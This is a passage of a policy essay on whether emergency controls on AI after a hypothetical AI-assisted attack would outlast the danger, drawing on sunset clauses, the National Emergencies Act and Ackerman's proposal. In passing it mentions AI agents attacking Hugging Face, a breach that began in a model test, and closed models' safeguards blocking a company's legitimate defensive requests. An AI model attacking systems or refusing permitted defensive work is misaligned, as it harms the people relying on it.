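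Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 177 days before December 3. By Raschka's measure, then, a model about as able as the one the government took off the market in June was available six months later in a form that anyone running it could alter. The scores compare general ability, and open models are probably further behind in cyber skills, which were the reason for the June order. Even so, a control that covers one capability of closed models seems useful for about half a year, unless the government can also stop the open copies. Control of the newest models doesn't expire this way, as long as training them takes a large data centre.

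A short gap could also tighten control. If officials saw open models undermining their rules for laboratories, they might extend those rules to the websites that host models, the clouds that run them and the chips in foreign data centres. They would then control any one capability only briefly, but supervise a wider range of companies.

### If the danger lasts

Wartime controls that outlive the war are suspect because the reason for them is gone. That objection doesn't apply to AI controls if AI stays dangerous, and lasting control may be the right response to what the attack revealed. The learning test is whether a well-informed legislature would adopt a control afresh. A control on AI doesn't fail this test merely by being old, so the ratchet objection has to be about whatever part of the control does more harm than good, given the danger that remains.

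Whether the new controls were justified would depend partly on the model's role in the attack. If investigators found that the model had supplied a step the attacker could not have taken without it, the case for testing models for that ability would become much stronger and stay that way. If the model had only saved him a few hours in a library, the country would have learned little about AI, and most of the new controls would be excessive from the start. The public would probably be equally afraid in either case.

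Suppose that licensing costs the country $2 billion a year in delays and lost research. American regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so an attack that killed 3,000 people would be a loss of roughly $39 billion. Licensing is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least a little over 5 percentage points. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, and licensing lowers the chance by only 1 point, its benefit is about $0.4 billion a year, which is $1.6 billion less than its cost. The legislature should then limit licensing to the newest models, where it still makes a difference, or drop it.

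This sum is crude because it leaves out attacks that kill far more than 3,000 people, which are the main reason for licensing, and the harm to liberty, which nobody knows how to price. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic will accept a licence that costs far more than the one in the example. But they should still want it to cover only the models that could do so, not every model that was impressive in the year of the attack.

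Controls can also make people less safe. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Zhipu's open-weight GLM to defend itself instead, according to @IT. A rule that had removed models like GLM would have left the company with worse tools. One incident can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, but it shows that a legislature should count lost defences among a control's harms.

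The controls in force at the peak have mixed results on this test. Compulsory testing of new models passes easily while the danger lasts. Keeping every result secret is harder to defend, because officials could publish how many models failed without explaining how to build a weapon. A withdrawal order fails once the company has fixed the flaw. A ban on publishing weights passes only for models well ahead of those foreign developers have already released. State direction of laboratories would pass only if it met a need that testing and contracts could not.

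### Publication and state control are both hard to reverse

If a government keeps too little control of AI, someone may publish a model that helps people kill on a large scale, and nobody could then recall the copies. But keeping too much control may give the state powers over a general-purpose technology that no later government gives up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way of regaining it. By a similar standard, the danger from a published model may be reversible even though its publication isn't. Software companies can patch the flaws that a model finds, and governments can stockpile vaccines against a pathogen it helps to design. State control that has lasted thirty years may still be reversible, but it becomes permanent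 if it disables the things that could correct it, such as elections, courts, journalists and experts who don't work for the government.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave perhaps the strongest argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, but it cannot put a ball back once drawn. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, he argues, somebody in a large enough population would want to use one, and ordinary policing would not stop every attempt. Civilisation would then need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance to survive. Bostrom does not claim to know that a black ball exists, and he accepts that building total surveillance risks tyranny even if nobody intends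 it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that a future totalitarian government could last longer than those of the twentieth century. He thought those states softened or fell largely because their leaders died and the successors changed course, and because people could see that life was better in freer countries. New technology could help a regime control its succession and watch its opponents, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warned that policies against other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

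Bostrom and Caplan each accept that the danger the other describes is real, but they differ about how often recovery is possible. If defences usually catch up with a published capability, as they do with most software flaws, permanent state control is not worth the danger it brings. If one published model could let a few people kill millions before any defence was ready, Caplan has to show that the state's powers would be worse than that. The evidence so far is mostly about cyber skills, where defenders can send out a patch within days. Biology is the harder case because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, although a weapon maker also faces practical obstacles that a hacker doesn't.

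An attack using a published AI model could lead to a government crackdown, so people who fear state power have a reason to want some limits on publishing dangerous models beforehand. The prospect of control can also prompt publication. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP for free after a Senate bill made him fear that the government would soon restrict strong encryption. Developers who expected a ban on open weights could likewise release their models before it took effect.

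Concentrating the best models and researchers in one secret government project would carry a similar risk. A spy would need to penetrate only one place, and a president who wanted to misuse the technology would find it ready. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but recommends that it plan from the start for theft of model weights and for power grabs from inside. She wants a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the project from training a new model. Rivals who learned of the project might also start their own and take fewer precautions to catch up.

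A government that delays the publication of model weights can still allow it later, but it can't reverse publication once it has happened. This favours a pause on releasing the most dangerous weights when officials are unsure. But the argument works only if the delay can end, and the ratchet thesis gives reasons to doubt that it would. A limit renewed every year for thirty years would have lost the advantage that justified it. The case for a temporary limit therefore depends on whether a legislature can keep it temporary, and on how much safety it adds when foreign developers are only months behind.

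### How far the ratchet might run

The table shows where control in the United States might stand ten years after the attack. The percentages are judgements, and a careful reader of the same evidence could halve or double most of them. They apply only if the model's help was essential to the attack, because a lesser role would make a smaller ratchet more likely.

| Outcome | What the attack would have added | Judged chance |
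|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | Nothing beyond the rules that were coming anyway | 15% |
| Narrow access rules | Compulsory tests, and vetted users for the most dangerous abilities | 45% |
| Licensed industry | Government approval of large developers or of each frontier model | 25% |
| Control of computing and publication | Permits for large training runs, and a working ban on publishing the strongest weights | 10% |
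| State direction or ownership | A government project that does most frontier work | 5% |

Narrow access rules are the most likely outcome because they combine most of the features that seem to help powers survive. They are cheap and partly secret, and private companies do the daily work. They also let the largest companies sell nearly everything they make. The government and the companies ended up with something close to this in June 2026, after a much smaller scare.

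Congress would have to pass a licensing law while it was frightened, but the licensing requirement would then be hard to remove, and some proposals would make it harder still. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and would need a new approval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that fees from the companies would fund the new authority, so it would not depend on the annual budget. In Higgs's logjam, old controls stay in place when Congress can't agree, but under this plan a failure to vote could also put a company out of business, so companies would have good reason to keep politicians happy between renewals.

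Permits for computing would need to survive commercial pressure and foreign competition. They would be most likely to last if China had similar rules, because American companies could no longer argue that the permits helped a rival. They could also last if a second attack came before the first retrenchment had finished.

State ownership is the least likely form of control, but the government could come close to it by directing companies without formally taking them over. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services. A president could in principle use this power to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly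 lasted eight years for reactors and eighteen for fuel, even though the government had owned the industry from the start. Today's AI companies have rich owners who would oppose a state monopoly, so it would probably need something close to a war to last as long.

All of these chances would change if Congress acted before any disaster. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast their models' abilities grow. If the MONITOR Act passed in 2027 and an attack followed in 2029, licensing would have existed without the attack, so keeping it afterwards would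 not count as a ratchet.

Control of AI that outlasts the danger isn't likely while Trump is president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, points out that any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest compromise. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, though an attack could win them those votes within weeks.

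## How emergency powers over AI could be made to end

Legislatures have tried to keep emergency powers temporary by putting end dates in laws, requiring presidents and governors to renew their emergency declarations, and reserving the right to cancel those declarations. Judges have occasionally ruled that an emergency was over. Each method has been used long enough to show how it tends to fail.

### Sunset clauses

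A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In Higgs's account, old measures survive because Congress is usually gridlocked and can't agree to repeal them. With an end date, the same gridlock works against a measure, because its defenders have to find the votes to renew it.

Congress put end dates on sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance sections and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two let the FBI collect business records under secret court orders and wiretap a suspect who changed phones. Congress repeatedly renewed both, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. In 2015 it missed a renewal deadline by about a day, then passed a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records.

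In 2019 the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the remaining powers permanent. His request covered the smaller phone records programme that had replaced bulk collection, although the NSA had already shut it down, and the power over unaffiliated suspects, which the government had never used. Higgs would have expected this request, but the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the powers expired in March 2020. Agents could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

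Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, after newspapers exposed a wiretapping programme that President Bush had begun in secret after September 11. The law lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans, which the FBI can search. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but by 2026 a bipartisan group was insisting that the FBI get a warrant before searching Americans' messages.

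Congress twice postponed its decision on renewing Section 702. A 10-day extension moved the deadline to April 30 (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*). A second extension, which the House passed 261 to 111, moved it to June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Between the two, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Its concessions were heavier criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain its searches in writing (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. On June 11 the House defeated another extension, and Section 702 expired the next day for the first time. A separate dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies was going on at the same time (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance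 authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026).

Very little stopped when Section 702 expired. A special court approves the collection once a year, and the law lets it continue until that approval runs out, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The current approval lasts until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law expired. Companies that refuse to hand over messages still face fines of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. An AI law could easily have the same gap. If licence conditions and testing orders stayed valid for a year after the law behind them expired, those powers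 would in effect end a year later than Congress had voted for.

Congress can also avoid the decision that a sunset clause is supposed to force. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports Section 702, said in November that the only way to renew it that year was to attach it to a larger bill. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, more than two dozen advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill or any other bill that members could hardly vote against. Without a separate vote, members would not have to take a position on whether the FBI should need a warrant.

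The end date still gave the critics more influence than they would otherwise have had. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to "take the win" and renew the law before Democrats took control of Congress, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). He expected any version passed in 2027 to be very different. A lapse was also less frightening than the law's defenders claimed. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) points out that the government could still watch an urgent target by getting an ordinary court order. Legislators will find it easier to let an AI control expire if a narrower one remains in place.

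Even a small chance of refusal at each renewal adds up. If Congress renewed a power nine times out of ten, the power would have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of surviving five renewals. This may overstate how well sunset clauses work, because Congress can remove the end date when it renews a power. It removed most of the Patriot Act's end dates at the first renewal, so those provisions no longer needed renewing.

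### The National Emergencies Act

Presidents can also unlock powers by declaring a national emergency. In the early 1970s a Senate committee searched federal law and found 470 provisions that gave the president extra authority during an emergency, including the power to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* recounts that four old emergencies were still in effect. One of them, which President Truman declared during the Korean War, had later served as a legal basis for the embargo on Cuba.

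The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president had to publish each declaration, name the statutes he was using, and report his orders and spending to Congress. An emergency would lapse after a year unless he renewed it. Both houses had to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, and could end it by a simple majority without his signature.

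Little of this has worked. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress cannot cancel executive actions without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Congress amended the Act, so ending an emergency against the president's will now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Ackerman (2004) found in *The Emergency Constitution* that neither house had ever held the meeting required every six months. A federal court had declined to treat the requirement as binding. The president can renew an emergency each year by signing a notice and publishing it in the Federal Register.

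Congress has tested its power to end an emergency a few times since then. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. In 2023 Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution about a month before he had planned to end it. So the power seems to work when the president agrees, but a president who agrees can end the emergency without Congress.

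Nearly fifty US national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets, and presidents of both parties have renewed it since. Most of the others impose sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote. The obvious fix is for each emergency to lapse unless Congress approves it. A bill to require approval within 30 days cleared a Senate committee in 2019 but went no further.

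That reform would also miss an important way for the government to control AI. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was based on a permanent export law, so there was no declaration for Congress to approve or refuse.

### Judges and state legislatures

The rent control cases are the clearest American example of judges ending an emergency. Congress limited rents in Washington in 1919 because the war had brought in more workers than the city could house. Justice Holmes's opinion in *Block v. Hirsh* upheld the law in 1921 as a temporary response to the shortage. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair*, in 1924, a landlord argued that the shortage was over. Holmes wrote that a court need not ignore an obvious mistake when a law's validity depends on the facts it declares. He thought the law could no longer stand on the facts of 1924, but the disputed rent order dated from 1922, so the Court sent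 the case back for evidence about conditions that year.

In *Holmes on Emergencies*, Vermeule finds a general method in these opinions, in which judges declare both the start and the end of an emergency as soon as they can. The drawback is serious, because on Holmes's view government need not respect any rights while the emergency lasts. The method has also long been out of favour. The Supreme Court rejected the emergency argument when Roosevelt's lawyers relied on it in 1935, and after 1937 it mostly upheld economic laws without asking whether there was an emergency.

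Ackerman doubts that judges can do this for terrorism. He accepts that they often defer to the government in a crisis and reassert themselves a decade or two later, but thinks this works only if crises come once or twice in a lifetime. If attacks are more frequent, he argues, each new one comes before the courts have repaired the damage from the last. The same would be true of AI if incidents as serious as the invented attack happened every few years. Secrecy would also make it hard for judges to tell whether the danger had passed.

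State courts and voters limited governors' powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under a 1976 Michigan law, a declared emergency lapsed after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. When the legislature refused in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law that set no time limit. The state supreme court struck that law down in October. Within days the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under a different statute.

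Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could declare a disaster for 90 days and renew the declaration himself. The legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency in June 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the vote had no effect unless the governor had a chance to veto it, much as the US Supreme Court had held in 1983. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's agreement. The governor had renewed a declaration about opioid addiction every 90 days since January 2018. Under the new rule it lapsed in August 2021 because legislative leaders would not extend it, while overdoses were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year.

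The Cato Institute complains that such reforms came after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than necessary. But they did change who has to act. A governor in Pennsylvania needs the legislature's approval to extend an emergency, while a president can usually extend one without Congress.

### Ackerman's rising majority

Under Ackerman's proposal, the president could act alone for a week, or for up to two weeks if Congress was not in session. Congress could then approve the emergency by a simple majority, but each renewal would need a larger share of votes than the last. The thresholds, counted against the full membership of each house, are as follows.

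| Stage of the emergency | Share needed | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than half | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, 21 senators could end the emergency about seven months after an attack. Ackerman thinks this would make presidents more careful from the start, because they would soon need their opponents' votes. It would also let a nervous legislator support the emergency twice and then vote against it without looking weak. Because presidents might hide embarrassing facts to win those votes, he would give the opposition most of the seats on the oversight committees and the right to see every document.

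Ackerman prefers this to a fixed limit. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency for up to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60 days, after which it must end even if the danger continues. He warns that a government still facing a real danger would then be tempted to break the law.

South Africa's parliament can approve an emergency by a simple majority, but after the first few months every extension needs 60%. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats and could have met that threshold alone. An American party rarely could. The Democrats' 259 House seats, for example, fell two short of 60%. During the pandemic, South Africa's government bypassed the 60% rule by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament.

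When the House voted on Section 702, the three-year renewal won 55% of the votes cast, which would have failed at Ackerman's second stage, while the six-week extension won 70%. Legislators seem much more willing to grant short renewals, so a series of two-month extensions might last longer than he expects. Even an 80% threshold would be no obstacle straight after an attack, since the House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66.

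Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, argue that Ackerman's whole plan is a mistake. They say it is vague about which powers an emergency would unlock and who would choose them, and they doubt that a statute can bind Congress to supermajority votes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his *Korematsu* dissent that a ruling approving a wartime abuse "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later governments to pick up. Ackerman would separate the emergency from ordinary law so that it left no such precedent. They also object to this, because they think courts need to remember how they once justified a wrong. They would rather work within the existing Constitution, and point to the Supreme Court's long struggle with Cold War security cases as evidence that it can cope.

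They also argue that his emergency regime is unconstitutional if it allows things the Constitution forbids, and gives the country nothing new if it doesn't. This argument is strong against a plan built around detaining suspects without trial, but weaker against using rising majorities for AI. Congress could probably authorise an order to withdraw a dangerous model under its normal powers, without suspending anyone's rights. The rising majority would then serve only to limit the order. It remains doubtful that the supermajority rule could bind Congress, because a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary majority if the president agreed.

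### Triggers and time limits for AI

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed limits on governors' emergency powers over AI. A governor would need objective findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or an AI company's warning without outside verification would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would last for a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers governors could use, which would not include commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

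The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to write a good trigger for emergency powers. The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

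Other proposals leave the trigger to officials' judgment. In November California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The outline of the federal SAFE AI Act uses the words "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither specifies what evidence would count. A looser trigger would cover more unforeseen dangers, but also more disputes that are really about something else. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June 2026 order against the company, which is a reason to require an outside finding before an order lasts more than a few days.

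The 14-day limit would have made little difference in that case, because an order issued on June 12 would have lapsed on June 26, four days before the government lifted the last controls. The limit would matter far more after a large attack, when officials might leave an order in place for months.

A lapse rule also assumes that the legislature can meet, which an AI-driven cyberattack on a state's government might prevent. Thirty-five state constitutions contain some version of a "continuity of government" provision, based on a template that the federal government circulated during the Cold War in case of nuclear attack. State legislatures have rarely used these provisions, courts have barely interpreted them, and legal scholars have paid much more attention to governors. It is therefore unclear exactly which disasters would trigger the provisions or what the legislature could then do. If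 the legislature could not meet, a governor might argue that the deadline for approval did not apply. One proposal is to settle the meaning of these provisions, or amend them, before an AI emergency.

### When the danger doesn't end

None of these methods was designed for a lasting danger. A fixed limit, like Poland's, would end the controls on AI while models were still dangerous. Renewal by signature would keep the controls in place for decades, as it has kept the Iranian emergency going. A judge applying Holmes's test would find that the emergency was continuing and uphold almost any measure. Ackerman admits that his plan suits countries that suffer occasional attacks, and that no legal structure would protect liberty if attacks came too often.

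It makes more sense to separate the emergency from the continuing danger. Pennsylvania's experience with opioids is a rough model. The state ended its special powers while addiction continued, and went on dealing with it through ordinary laws and budgets. After an AI misuse disaster, an order to withdraw a model could last 14 days without a vote, and each extension would then need a larger majority. Compulsory testing would go through Congress as an ordinary law, open to debate, amendment and challenge in court. That law would expire, perhaps every five years, unless renewed by a separate vote, and no orders made under it would outlast it. Some controls would last a long time under this arrangement, which may be right if the danger does too.

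Each renewal would still need to depend on evidence that could count against it. New York's council, for example, keeps finding that the city's housing emergency continues. "Fresh evidence" may amount to little more than an agency's assurance that AI is still dangerous, which will be true of some models for as long as anyone can foresee. A better test would be how much protection a control adds. Independent testers could compare what a novice can do with a restricted model and what the novice can do with freely available tools. If the model made no difference, the restriction on it would lapse automatically.

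This off-ramp suits AI because open-weight models have usually matched closed ones within months, but it has weaknesses. The testers might need access to classified benchmarks, and the agency running the controls would have some influence over who they were. A foreign developer could end an American restriction by publishing a comparable model. The restriction would do little good by then, but officials would be reluctant to admit it. They could also argue that slowing the spread of an ability is useful even after the first copy is out, because a thousand competent attackers are worse than a hundred. This argument might justify keeping a restriction longer for pathogens, where a defence can take years.

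### Hold off, or legislate early

People who accept the ratchet thesis draw opposite conclusions from it. One is that the government should build no controls on AI now. Any agency created today could expand after a disaster, with its staff, files and allies in Congress already in place. Laws also remain available for later use, as the Espionage Act did, and one written for AI would give officials more authority over it than the export law behind the June order. Many libertarians find this argument persuasive, and can add that controls passed before a disaster may never be needed.

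The other conclusion is that controls will come after a disaster whatever anyone does now, so it is better to write limited ones while people are calm. An April 2026 opinion article in The Progressive, by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers, calls for legislation that is ready to pass as soon as a crisis begins, and for a legal power, created in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. The Cato Institute shares the concern about timing but wants instead to restrict the powers that governors already have.

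The difference affects how well early legislation keeps state control low. In the worked example at the start, a crisis left 20 points of extra control behind. Suppose that an early law creating new powers adds 6 points whether or not a disaster happens, and that a disaster then adds only 8 more because some of the powers a panic would create already exist. Without the early law, the expected increase is 20 times the chance of a disaster. With it, the expected increase is 6 plus 8 times that chance, which is lower only if a disaster is more likely than not. If the early law merely limits existing powers, it doesn't add the 6 points, so the expected increase is lower with the law at any probability above zero.

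These invented numbers leave out the main reason for early controls, which is that they might prevent the disaster. Testing that stopped an attack would also prevent the crackdown that would have followed. Someone who thinks testing works therefore has a reason to accept the 6 points even if a disaster is fairly unlikely, but that reason disappears for anyone who thinks attackers would use an open-weight model instead.

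The argument also depends on whether a law written in advance would restrain a frightened Congress. Proposals prepared before a crisis can also be used in a crackdown, as the Patriot Act showed, and Congress could later expand the modest powers in an early AI law. Congress can also draft a law badly in calm times. It had years to consider the National Emergencies Act and still let the president renew emergencies without its approval.

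But a law passed before an attack would probably change the starting point of the debate afterward. If the law already allowed a 14-day withdrawal order, officials who wanted more would have to explain why 14 days was not enough. Without it, they would rely on whatever old statutes they could stretch, and the company that received the order might be the only one able to object.
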